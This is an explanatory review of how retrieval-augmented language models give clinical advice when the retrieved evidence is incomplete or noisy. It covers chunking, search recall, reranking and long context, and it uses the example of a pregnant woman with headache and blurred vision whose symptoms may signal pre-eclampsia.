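# Safety of retrieval-augmented language models in clinical advice when the retrieved evidence is incomplete or noisy

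## What is a retrieval-augmented clinical assistant, and what makes its evidence incomplete or noisy?

A retrieval-augmented clinical assistant is a program that answers medical questions by searching a collection of documents and using a language model to write an answer from the passages it finds. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which word comes next in a very large body of text. The model then writes by repeating that prediction. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, where nobody can look up a fact or trace its origin. Language models also produce fluent statements that have no basis, called hallucinations. Answering from the parameters alone is called closed-book answering. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead adds retrieved passages to the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts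 to write.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. Replacing the index updated the system's knowledge without retraining, and a person could read the text behind an answer. When human raters compared pairs of generated quiz questions, they found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain model more factual in 7.1%. On a standard set of questions, the system still gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. This matters for medicine because the model still draws on knowledge stored in its parameters after retrieval, and the wording of an answer may not show which parts came from that knowledge and which from the retrieved text.

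### Why medicine adopted the design

Medical knowledge changes faster than developers retrain models. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. With retrieval, a hospital can add this year's guideline or its own protocol to the documents the model draws on, without retraining it. Clinicians also want to see the source of a recommendation before they act on it, and a retrieval system can cite the passages it fetches.

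The third attraction of retrieval is that the model hallucinates less. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiology consultation system whose hallucination rate fell from 8% to zero after its developers added retrieval. Across the studies it reviews, however, the gains in accuracy were inconsistent for larger models. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as a way to reduce hallucination, not eliminate it, and warns that citations can make an answer look better founded than it is.

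### From documents to an answer

A guideline can run to hundreds of pages, so developers first cut it into passages. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) built a system on medical textbooks, keeping each passage within one section and ending it at a full stop. When they cut passages at a fixed length instead, in preliminary runs, the system did about as well as with no retrieval. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) describes an assistant of the same name for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, which draws on 87 guideline documents cut into 63,650 passages. Each passage is stored with its source, page number and the headings above it.

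Next, a second and smaller model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in MAM-AI). Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the system ranks every passage vector *p* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{similarity}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

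This is search by meaning, so it can match "my sight has gone blurry" to a passage about visual disturbance although the two share no words. It is less dependable with exact strings such as drug names, so many systems also run a keyword search. The usual method, BM25, scores a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words. A hybrid system merges the two rankings. Sultana and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by adding up 1/(*k* + its rank) across the two lists, where *k* is a constant.

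Both searches are fast but rough, so a slower model called a reranker then reads the question together with each candidate passage, scores the pair, and puts the candidates in a better order. In Sultana and colleagues' system, the searches return up to 150 candidates, and the reranker's top six go into the prompt, within a limit of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). MAM-AI passes on three passages from a library of 63,650. The language model receives the selected passages along with its instructions and the question, and writes an answer, usually with citations. The passages left out don't contribute to the answer, except where the model's parameters happen to hold the same facts.

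### A headache in pregnancy

Suppose a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant asks an assistant what to do about a severe headache and blurred vision. A search for "headache" will find many pages. *Headaches*, a page from Scotland's public health information service, NHS inform, advises people to rest, drink fluids and take painkillers such as paracetamol. This is good advice for most headaches. Splitting the page at its headings turns the advice into a self-contained passage that matches her question well.

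Her pregnancy changes the advice because severe headache and disturbed vision can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure. WHO's *Pre-eclampsia* (2025) reports that it affects 3–8% of women who give birth. WHO attributes around 42,000 maternal deaths in 2023 to hypertensive disorders as a group. NICE (2019), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians in its guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy to advise pregnant women with these symptoms to see a healthcare professional immediately. The NHS's *Pre-eclampsia* page tells patients to call the maternity unit and lists seizures, stroke and stillbirth among the complications. A woman who rests and waits for the paracetamol to work may delay urgent care.

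A qualifier is a condition that limits a piece of advice, and a decisive qualifier changes what the patient should do. Here, the decisive qualifier is the pregnancy, together with what these two symptoms can mean during it. NHS inform tells pregnant women with a headache to contact their GP practice immediately, but this warning is under a different heading from the self-care list, so a passage containing only the list omits it. The NHS's *Headaches* page for England does not mention pregnancy. An assistant that received the whole page would find advice to get an urgent GP appointment or call NHS 111 for a headache with vision problems. That is much safer than rest, but it does not mention the likely danger or the maternity unit.

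### Incomplete evidence, noisy evidence and misused evidence

Evidence is incomplete when the retrieved passages lack something that a correct and safe answer needs, whether a whole passage or one qualifier. The self-care list on its own is incomplete for this woman, but it may be all that a man with a mild headache after a long day at a screen needs. Completeness therefore depends on who is asking, and nobody can judge whether a passage is sufficient from the passage alone. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), about an assistant built in India, describes much the same danger, that a passage can be on the topic and still omit "a decisive qualifier".

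Evidence is noisy when the retrieved passages include material that is irrelevant, outdated, contradictory, wrong, or about a different drug, disease or population. For the woman with the headache, a passage on cluster headache or a withdrawn guideline with an older blood-pressure threshold would be noise. Noise is harder to spot when it concerns a similar population. Jha and colleagues' triage rules classify severe headache with vision changes as a crisis in pregnancy but as a same-day problem after birth. A passage that applied the second rule would look relevant but give her the wrong level of urgency.

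Retrieved evidence is often both incomplete and noisy. If the prompt includes only three passages, each irrelevant one takes a place that a missing warning might have filled. Including more passages makes the warning more likely to appear, but also adds irrelevant text. Sultana and colleagues kept their limit low because much longer contexts reduced accuracy.

Common measures of retrieval also tend to detect either noise or gaps, but not both. *Ragas* (2023), a widely used method for scoring RAG systems automatically, rates context relevance as high when the retrieved text contains only what the question requires, so this measure penalises noise. *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and assessing such systems, defines context recall as the share of statements in a reference answer that the retrieved text supports. This measure exposes gaps, but only if someone has written a reference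 answer that includes the qualifier.

Sometimes a model misuses adequate evidence. If the pre-eclampsia passage was in the prompt and the answer still recommended rest, the error occurred in generation, and better search would not have helped. Kim and colleagues evaluated the stages separately by having medical experts label which passages were relevant, which ones the model used, and what the final answer contained. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used only 49% of the relevant passages it received.

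A reader of the finished answer usually cannot tell whether retrieval missed the evidence or the model misused it. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's AI search summaries. Asked whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, the system replied that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return, and cited a source. That source says the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. This information may never have reached the model, or the model may have left it out, and finding out requires inspecting the prompt. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157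 studies of health-care RAG systems and found that only 47 assessed retrieval separately from the final answer.

### Faithful, correct, complete, safe

Four properties of an answer are easy to run together, and the headache case pulls them apart.

Under the definition that Ragas uses, an answer is faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved passages. The usual score is the fraction of claims that are supported. The human raters in the ragR study judged support "by the supplied context only, not general truth". Correctness is whether the claims are true. Completeness compares the answer with what experts judge it must contain. Kim and colleagues count how many "must-have" statements an answer covers, and Ren counts key facts from a physician's list, with half credit for a partial mention.

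Safety is about what happens if somebody acts on the answer. Ren grades it as safe, minor concern, potentially harmful, or dangerous, based on how the answer could lead to harm. A dangerous answer would cause harm if a person followed it at face value.

Now let the assistant have only the self-care passage, and compare three answers it might give the pregnant woman.

| Answer | Faithful to the passage? | Claims correct? | Complete? | Safe? |
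|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest, drink plenty of fluids and take paracetamol." | Yes | Yes, for headaches in general | No | No |
| "In pregnancy this can be pre-eclampsia. Call your maternity unit now." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "This can be pre-eclampsia, which affects one pregnant woman in three. Call your maternity unit now." | No | No, the figure is far too high | Yes | Yes |

The first answer scores 100% for faithfulness, and a grader who checked each claim against a textbook would find nothing false. Yet it is the only dangerous answer of the three. The second is the answer she needs, but it would fail a faithfulness check because the passage doesn't mention pregnancy. When the evidence is this incomplete, the model can be safe only by going beyond it, which designers of RAG systems try to prevent.

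Noise can likewise make it unsafe for a model to follow the evidence faithfully. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in real trial reports with toxic substances and household objects, and found that models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence without question.

Correctness is also a poor measure of safety. Dangerous errors are rare compared with ordinary ones, so a model can become more accurate on average and still make the few errors that could kill a patient. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) makes this point about radiology questions. Of the 157 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review, only 41 measured faithfulness and only 45 included any formal measure of safety.

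### Who asks, and who can catch a mistake

Patients already use these systems, often without having chosen to, because search engines place generated summaries above their results. Wong and colleagues cite a survey in which almost a third of American adults used generative AI for health information. A patient typically asks alone, and no professional checks the answer before the patient acts on it. The woman with the headache asks because she does not know that pregnancy changes the meaning of her symptoms, so she cannot notice that the answer left it out.

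Nurses and midwives have training and a patient in front of them, but perhaps no specialist nearby. Ren built MAM-AI for facilities in Zanzibar where many of the nurses who deliver babies lack midwifery training to international standards, the guidelines are long and the internet connection is unreliable. It remains a research prototype, with no data yet from clinical use. "Call the maternity unit" is sufficient advice for the pregnant woman but nearly useless to the midwife on duty there, who has to treat her. The qualifiers that matter most in an answer also differ between the two. One passage in MAM-AI's collection lists the conditions for withholding or delaying the maintenance dose of magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures in pre-eclampsia: breathing slower than 16 breaths a minute, absent knee reflexes, or too little urine over the previous four hours. An answer that gave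 the dose without those conditions could be faithful to a neighbouring passage and still put the patient at risk. A midwife who has given the drug many times would probably notice the omission, but one who needed to look it up might not.

Some retrieval-augmented assistants are made for doctors. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared eight commercial tools, including OpenEvidence. Most doctors would question "rest and paracetamol" as advice for a pregnant woman with blurred vision, since basic training covers the link to pre-eclampsia. They are more likely to miss an omission on questions outside their own specialty, which they are also more likely to look up, and Portincasa and colleagues list over-reliance among the known hazards of AI assistance. Citations don't help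 much with omissions, because a doctor can check that a cited source supports a sentence, but a passage the search never returned has no citation. Even someone who read the whole NHS headache page would find nothing there about pregnancy.

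## How does the qualifier that decides the advice get lost before the model sees it?

A warning can drop out at any step between a published guideline and the prompt. The developers may never have collected the document that contains it. Splitting the document into passages may have separated the warning from the advice it limits. The search may return similar passages that lack the warning, or rank it too low to be included in the prompt. The model can't detect the omission from its prompt, which contains a handful of readable, on-topic passages either way.

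### Text that never enters the index

If an assistant's only source on headaches were the NHS page for England, no search method could find the link to pre-eclampsia. Someone would have to notice the gap and add a document that covers it.

A document can also be in the collection with part of its text missing. Many embedding models read only a limited length of text, so anything past the limit is lost unless the developer splits long documents. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that guidelines do not cover, measures this loss. With one embedding model, the top ten results included 87.5% of the relevant documents when the researchers split documents and questions into overlapping pieces of up to 512 tokens, but 66.0% when they kept only the first 512 tokens of each.

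Guidelines also put many of their conditions in flowcharts, which software may not convert into searchable text. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, indexed 26 clinical guidelines (3,619 pages in English and Chinese) and tested the index with 199 questions whose source they knew. They converted flowcharts into text for only one English guideline. One question, about short-term insulin for newly diagnosed diabetes, depended on a flowchart in a Chinese guideline. A doctor reading the PDF would have seen the chart, but the evidence came 67th in the search results.

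### Where one passage ends and the next begins

Splitting does the most obvious damage to tables. If a dose lands in one passage and its column heading in another, the model may receive "2.5 mg twice daily" with no sign of which patients it is for. Lin and Du therefore made each table row a separate passage and repeated the column headings in it. For questions that depended on a table, this put the exact source in the top five results 75% of the time, against 51% when they stored each element of the page without its context. Their method did worse on questions about ordinary text, 44% against 54%, because it combined several paragraphs into one long passage, so the relevant sentence counted for less in the match. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes the same trade-off in European heart guidelines,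 where large passages dilute a recommendation and very small ones lose the context it needs.

Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic compared methods of splitting text into passages in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*. They merged textbook chapters on rhinoplasty (nose surgery) into one document and built four assistants on it that differed only in how the passages were prepared. All four used the same embedding model, passed the five best-matching passages to the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, and answered the same 30 questions about recovery. Two doctors rated the answers. In the table, precision is the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search retrieved.

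| Splitting method | Precision | Recall | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, about 1,000 characters | 0.17 | 0.40 | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Sentences grouped by subject into six passages | 0.33 | 0.75 | 9 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Single factual statements, packed together up to 500 words | 0.39 | 0.71 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Adaptive: a passage grows until the subject changes or it reaches 500 words | 0.50 | 0.88 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

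In one of their examples, the source tells patients to start rinsing the nose with saline after the surgeon removes the splints, and adds that they should not rinse while the nose is actively bleeding. Such caveats often come in the next sentence, where a fixed-length cut can separate them from the instruction. Answers based on the adaptive passages included these caveats more often.

The gap between the top and bottom rows is large, but the study is small and its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.10 to 0.70 with fixed-length passages and from 0.69 to 1.00 with adaptive ones. Only the adaptive passages carried short generated headings, so the boundaries may not account for all of the improvement. The grouped version produced six passages and the system retrieved five, so the model must have seen most of the document every time, yet it gave only nine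 fully accurate answers. Gomez-Cabello and colleagues propose a measure called "Safety-Clause Recall", the proportion of answers that include the exceptions and warning signs that apply. They did not report it for these 30 questions, though it would be the most useful result to have.

Other evidence also suggests that splitting text loses needed information, but that it is not the largest source of loss. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, retrieval succeeded on all ten test questions when a textbook was split by meaning, and on eight when it was split at fixed lengths. Apawti (2026), in *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, classified the failures of an assistant built on Dutch guidelines for family doctors. On questions that described a patient, splitting had broken a link between facts in 15%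 of cases, while the search had missed needed evidence in 31%. A language model assigned these labels and nobody checked them at scale, so the ratio is more useful than the exact figures.

Better boundaries also can't help when the guideline's author put the qualifier in a different section. Lin and Du found that splitting at headings put the right page in the top five results for 87.4% of questions, about the same as their more elaborate method (87.9%). But on the NHS inform headache page, a heading separates the self-care advice from the warning for pregnant women. An adaptive method would probably split there too, since the subject changes. The search then has to retrieve both passages.

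### Similar text without the condition

A qualifier may be only six words in a two-hundred-word passage, so passages with and without it can have nearly the same vector, and the one without it may match the question slightly better. Sometimes the qualifier isn't similar to the question at all. Nakajima (2026) points out in *MedBeads*, a proposal for organising patient records for AI systems, that a laboratory result may share no vocabulary with the drug whose safety it changes. A search for the drug is therefore unlikely to return that result.

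Passages about the wrong disease cause a related problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, study what engineers call hard negatives: passages close to the question in meaning but about a clinically distinct condition. In their method, a language model first writes two short texts, *H*⁺ describing the likely right answer and *H*⁻ describing the most plausible wrong one. The search then scores each passage *d* by its similarity to one minus its similarity to the other:

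$$S(d) = \text{Sim}(d, H^{+}) - \lambda \, \text{Sim}(d, H^{-})$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over three sets of medical questions, accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with the weakest of three answering models and from 61% to 68% with the strongest. These were multiple-choice and yes/no questions, though, and the model saw the answer options before it wrote the two texts. A patient's question comes without options. If a model took the pregnant woman's headache for migraine and named pre-eclampsia as the tempting mistake, the formula would push down the very passage she needs.

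Word search fails differently. In Apawti's example, a patient's question about a "heart attack" will not match a guideline that only uses "myocardial infarction". Patients also often describe symptoms, while guidelines are organised by diagnosis and treatment. Apawti suggests this mismatch is why the search missed evidence for 31% of the questions that described a patient but only 10% of plain factual ones.

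Mixed languages make it even harder to match a patient's question to a guideline. Users of Jha and colleagues' Indian maternal-health assistant write in English, Hindi and Assamese, sometimes within one message, and a Hindi word typed in Latin letters matches neither an English guideline nor one in Hindi script. Models that sort such messages by urgency also do worse on the Latin-letter versions, according to *Script Gap* (2025). Jha and colleagues tested translating everything into English before the search on 781 real questions, with a language model grading the answers from 1 (best) to 3. Translation made the answers slightly worse on correctness (1.65 against 1.60 without translation), completeness (1.95 against 1.87) and flagging emergencies (1.28 against 1.24). The team suggests that translation blurs how patients describe a symptom and its severity. Their system searches with the original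 words and translates only for the reranker, which needs English.

Word search and embedding search miss different passages, so combining them recovers some of what each one misses. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tested both on 59 questions about American guidelines for preventive care. Word search alone and one of the embedding models alone each put the answer in the top three passages for 41% of questions. Together they reached 54%, which still left almost half of the questions without the answer in the prompt.

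### How much of the evidence makes the cut

Jha and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence for a question the search retrieves. They built a benchmark of 100 artificial questions from their own collection of maternal-health guidance. For each question, they drew a passage at random, gathered similar passages, and had a language model write a short, patient-style question that needed several of them to answer. They then searched again with the finished question to find more candidate passages. A language model labelled each candidate as direct (it bears on the answer), related (on the topic but insufficient) or irrelevant. Each question had 2 to 14 direct passages, with an average of 6.5.

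Let *D* be the set of direct passages for a question and *T_K* the first *K* passages the search returns. Then

$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{|D \cap T_K|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{Hit@}K = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \cap T_K \neq \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Recall@*K* is the fraction of the direct passages that the search found, and Hit@*K* is 1 if it found at least one and 0 otherwise. The table below shows the averages of both over 100 questions. The last column, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first direct passage, so it is higher when that passage comes early.

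| Search method | Recall@5 | Hit@5 | Recall@10 | Hit@10 | Recall@50 | Hit@50 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 0.182 | 0.43 | 0.223 | 0.53 | 0.374 | 0.65 | 0.341 |
| Meaning-based search | 0.237 | 0.67 | 0.354 | 0.80 | 0.645 | 0.91 | 0.492 |
| Hybrid, no reranker | 0.291 | 0.75 | 0.395 | 0.81 | 0.634 | 0.93 | 0.528 |
| Hybrid + medical reranker (MedCPT) | 0.292 | 0.74 | 0.430 | 0.88 | 0.634 | 0.93 | 0.479 |
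| Hybrid + general reranker (MiniLM) | 0.340 | 0.83 | 0.481 | 0.90 | 0.634 | 0.93 | 0.618 |

With the medical reranker, which the final system uses, the top ten passages included at least one direct passage for 88% of questions, but on average only 43% of the direct passages. The language model receives only seven passages, so between 29% and 43% of the direct passages reach it. Some of this loss is unavoidable because seven places can't hold 14 direct passages, but they could hold the average number for a question.

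A reranker only reorders the candidates it receives, so Recall@50 is 0.634 in all three hybrid rows. More than a third of the direct passages were not among the first 50 candidates, and no reranker can recover them. Jha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is ranking the evidence early, because 93% of questions had some direct passage in the pool. That holds for the first useful passage, but the search itself misses many of the others.

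Finding one good passage is a weak guarantee because the pieces of an answer are often in different places. Jha and colleagues give the example of a woman asking what the signs of pre-eclampsia are and when to seek care. The list of symptoms, the blood-pressure thresholds and the advice on when to go to hospital may all be in separate sections. Suppose a safe answer needs all three, and each has a 0.43 chance of being in the top ten. If the chances were independent, all three would arrive with probability

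$$0.43^3 \approx 0.08$$

or about one time in twelve. Independence is only a simplification. Passages on the same subject share vocabulary, so a question that finds one tends to find the others, and some questions are easier than others across the board. Both effects raise the odds of a full set. On the other side, passages compete for a fixed number of places, which lowers them.

The two published averages limit the share of questions that could have every passage they need. If 100 questions need three passages each and both averages apply to them, the retriever finds 129 of the 300 passages needed. It finds at least one for 88 of the questions, which accounts for 88 passages and leaves 41. Each of those questions needs two more to be complete, so at most 20 of the 100 can have all three passages, even though Hit@10 is 0.88.

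These numbers may overstate how often a decisive qualifier is lost, because direct passages can repeat each other, so an answer may be complete without all of them, and the labels don't mark which passage contains the qualifier. The numbers may also understate the problem. The candidates for labelling came from the same kind of search that the benchmark tests, so a relevant passage that this search can't find may never have received a label. An audit found that 5% of the unlabelled passages in the top ten were direct, but it checked only passages the search had returned. Jha and colleagues also wrote every question to be answerable from the collection, so the benchmark leaves out cases where the collection never contained the warning.

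### Why the lower-scoring reranker won

Jha and colleagues chose the medical reranker, MedCPT, although the general one scored higher on every early-rank measure in the table. MedCPT was trained on searches on PubMed, the main database of medical papers. When Jha and colleagues read through its results, they saw that it more often moved danger signs and advice to seek care towards the top, even where the wording was far from the patient's. The general reranker filters more strictly for passages that closely match the question, but someone who asks about a headache without knowing it could be dangerous needs more than a close match.

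They then compared the rerankers on the 781 real questions, keeping the rest of the system fixed. On the same 1-to-3 scale, where lower is better, the judge model rated the answers written with MedCPT better for correctness (1.57 against 1.62), completeness (1.71 against 1.80) and emergency flagging (1.22 against 1.26). These differences are small, and clinicians did not repeat the comparison. MedCPT scored worse on whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed to answer (2.48, against 1.94 for the general reranker and 2.05 with no reranker). So the better-rated answers came with weaker evidence for the question asked. Perhaps the danger signs made the model more careful, or perhaps it filled the gaps from its training, but these scores can't show which. Choosing MedCPT is defensible for a service whose worst error is a missed emergency, but the prompt may then lack information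 needed for other parts of the answer.

### Separating a failed search from a failed answer

An assistant that answers correctly from memory hides a failed search. Sivakumar and colleagues built RAG-X to expose such cases. For each question, it checks whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer, and a language model judges whether the reply sticks to the passages. Crossing the two checks gives four groups. Here are the results for their most accurate system, which gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, three passages for each of the 59 preventive-care questions:

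| | Reply sticks to the passages | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages contain the answer** | Effective use: 49.2% | Information blindness: 8.5% |
| **Passages lack the answer** | Lucky guess: 33.9% | Correct rejection: about 8% |

The table suggests that the search is the main thing to fix, because the passages lacked the answer for 42% of questions, while the model missed an answer that was in the passages for only 8.5%. A developer could not tell this from the system's accuracy alone, which was 71%. The passages also repeated each other. About 22% of the evidence in the top two was redundant, which wastes space when there is room for only three passages.

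Some of the "lucky guesses" may have been wrong, because Sivakumar and colleagues describe sorting replies by whether they stick to the passages, not by whether they are correct. The totals give a safer estimate. The system answered 71% of questions correctly but had the answer in its passages for only 57.6%, so at least 13 in every 100 replies were right without retrieved support. The judge still gave the system a high average score for sticking to its sources, 0.84 out of 1, so a team monitoring only that score would have missed the problem.

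### Does a long context window remove the problem?

Designers choose how many passages reach the model, and the limits on that choice have loosened. Sultana and colleagues allowed 1,200 tokens of evidence. The assistant in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* gives the model 20 passages of up to about 2,048 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 in all. Many current models can take in a whole guideline, which raises the question of why anyone should select passages from it.

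Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, gave GPT-5.2 either an entire Canadian guideline for concussion in children or only the three or five recommendations that a hybrid search ranked highest, and asked it 52 questions. The model had to cite the recommendations it used, and the researchers compared these citations with a reference list for each question.

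| What the model received | Recall of required recommendations | Precision of citations | Median time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45 seconds |
| Top 5 recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | 25 seconds |
| Top 3 recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | 25 seconds |

The perfect score should be treated with caution because Issaoui and colleagues reconstructed the reference lists afterwards from answers that an earlier version of their chatbot had given. They removed recommendations that a clinician had marked as wrong and added those marked as missing. The lists would therefore omit anything that both the earlier chatbot and the clinician overlooked, and they may favour what a model tends to cite.

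The low retrieval scores also have a simpler cause than bad search. This pilot mostly shows that the cut-off was far too low for these questions. With three recommendations, every citation was on the reference list, but recall was only 0.36. If the model cited all three each time, a typical list must have had about eight entries, too many for three recommendations to cover. The figures for five recommendations imply the same list length. A larger *K* might have closed much of the gap, but a developer would have to know how many recommendations each question needs, which varies.

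Giving the model the whole document avoids losing qualifiers when the document is split and its passages are ranked. It does not recover a warning that is in another document or in a flowchart the software failed to read. An assistant with one guideline can skip the search, but MAM-AI draws on 87 documents and Lin and Du's index covers 3,619 pages, so systems of that size still have to search for the right guideline to open.

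The model also has to find the qualifier in all that text. In the RAG-X experiments, three small models from 2024 did worse with the entire document than with three passages from it (54% against 71% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B), and one did worse with the entire document than with no document at all. GPT-5.2 did not show this weakness on the concussion guideline, so the problem may be largely solved in newer models for documents of that length. That test covered only one guideline and 52 questions, too few to establish whether the result holds for a collection of guidelines.

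Whatever the token limit, something will usually be left out of the context. Nakajima's *MedBeads* design therefore treats the limit as a safety setting and requires the software to list whatever it left out. Nakajima has built the software and run it on synthetic patient records, but has not tested whether such a list leads to safer answers. The list could alert the model to a warning that ranked eighth when there was room for seven, but not to a warning that the search never found.

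## What does a model say when its evidence is incomplete?

If the pregnant woman with the headache asks her question and the search returns only the self-care list, with no warning, the assistant could respond in six broad ways.

| Behaviour | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Fill the gap correctly from training | "In pregnancy this can be pre-eclampsia. Call your maternity unit now." |
| Fill the gap wrongly | "Blurred vision is normal in late pregnancy and clears up after the birth." |
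| Repeat the passage as if it were complete | "Rest, drink fluids and take paracetamol." |
| Hedge | "Rest and paracetamol usually help, but see a doctor if you are worried." |
| Ask | "Has anyone checked your blood pressure this week?" |
| Abstain | "The guidance I have does not cover headaches in pregnancy, so I can't advise you." |

Only the first reply is clearly safe. The question about blood pressure might lead to the right advice if she answers soon. The last reply is honest but gives her no reason to hurry, so abstaining can delay urgent care too. Separate experiments have measured how often each behaviour occurs, and most measure only one or two of the six.

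### Filling the gap from training

The most detailed evidence comes from an evaluation Kim and colleagues published in November 2025. They took 100 questions that patients had put to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered every question twice, once with no retrieval and once with the 16 best-matching passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and a collection of teaching articles. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages and the 800 answers. For each question, the experts had a list of statements from a reference answer that a response must include, with 1,925 statements across all the questions.

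The experts judged only 22% of the passages relevant, meaning that a passage at least partly supported one must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. On average, the passages for a question together supported 33% of its must-have statements (40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam cases). Nearly every answer in the retrieval arm was therefore based on incomplete evidence.

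Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Factuality per statement fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Coverage of the must-have statements fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements into three classes to find where the answers lost completeness. The percentages below are the share of each class that the answers included.

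| Class of must-have statement | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage supported it, and the answer cited that passage | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| A passage supported it, but the answer did not cite that passage | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| No passage supported it | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The bottom row shows that GPT-4o included 62.1% of the statements that none of its passages supported, so it must have drawn them from its training or worked them out from the question. It omitted the other 37.9%, but it omitted nearly as many (35.8%) when it had no passages, so most of these omissions are things the model tends to leave out anyway.

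The passages harmed Llama's answers more. Its coverage of unsupported statements fell by 6.5 points, about one in eight of those it had included without retrieval. A plausible explanation is that the model builds its answer around what it has just read and leaves out things it would otherwise have mentioned. GPT-4o's loss of 2.1 points may be partly chance, since both models ran at settings that make their answers vary between runs.

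The other two rows are harder to interpret. An answer that omits a statement has little reason to cite the passage that supports it, so omitted statements tend to fall in the middle row. Some of the rise in the first row and the fall in the second would therefore appear even if retrieval changed nothing on average, so these rows aren't enough to conclude that good evidence helps when the model cites it and hurts when it doesn't. The bottom row doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the passages.

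The study also partly measures how often a model fills a gap wrongly. Sources that were not among the retrieved passages made up 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's. The experts judged statements based on these sources to be true 96.4% of the time for GPT-4o and 85.0% for Llama, so about one in seven of these Llama statements was false but still had a citation next to it. Kim and colleagues could not find 77% of the sources that Llama had supplied itself, and many of those sources had invented titles or authors.

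Both models date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and would probably fill more gaps correctly, as GPT-4o did compared with Llama. But small models are still attractive to clinics that have to run their assistant offline, and Llama's results are a reason for caution about them. Must-have statements are also not always safety qualifiers. For the exam cases, GPT-4o itself picked the essential statements from the published explanations, and many are facts an examiner would look for. The rate for decisive qualifiers could be higher or lower.

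Kim and colleagues tested two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. One uses another model to filter out irrelevant passages. In the other, the answering model drafts an answer and searches with the draft instead of the question, which raised the share of passages the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. With both remedies, Llama scored up to 12 points higher than it did without retrieval, and GPT-4o up to 6.6 points higher. GPT-4o did not improve on the three sets where it already scored well.

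These tests measured accuracy on exam questions, so they don't show whether the remedies restore missing qualifiers. Either remedy could also remove a qualifier, because the filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages even after training on the experts' labels, and a search based on a mistaken first draft will look for more about the wrong condition.

### Evidence that is almost specific enough

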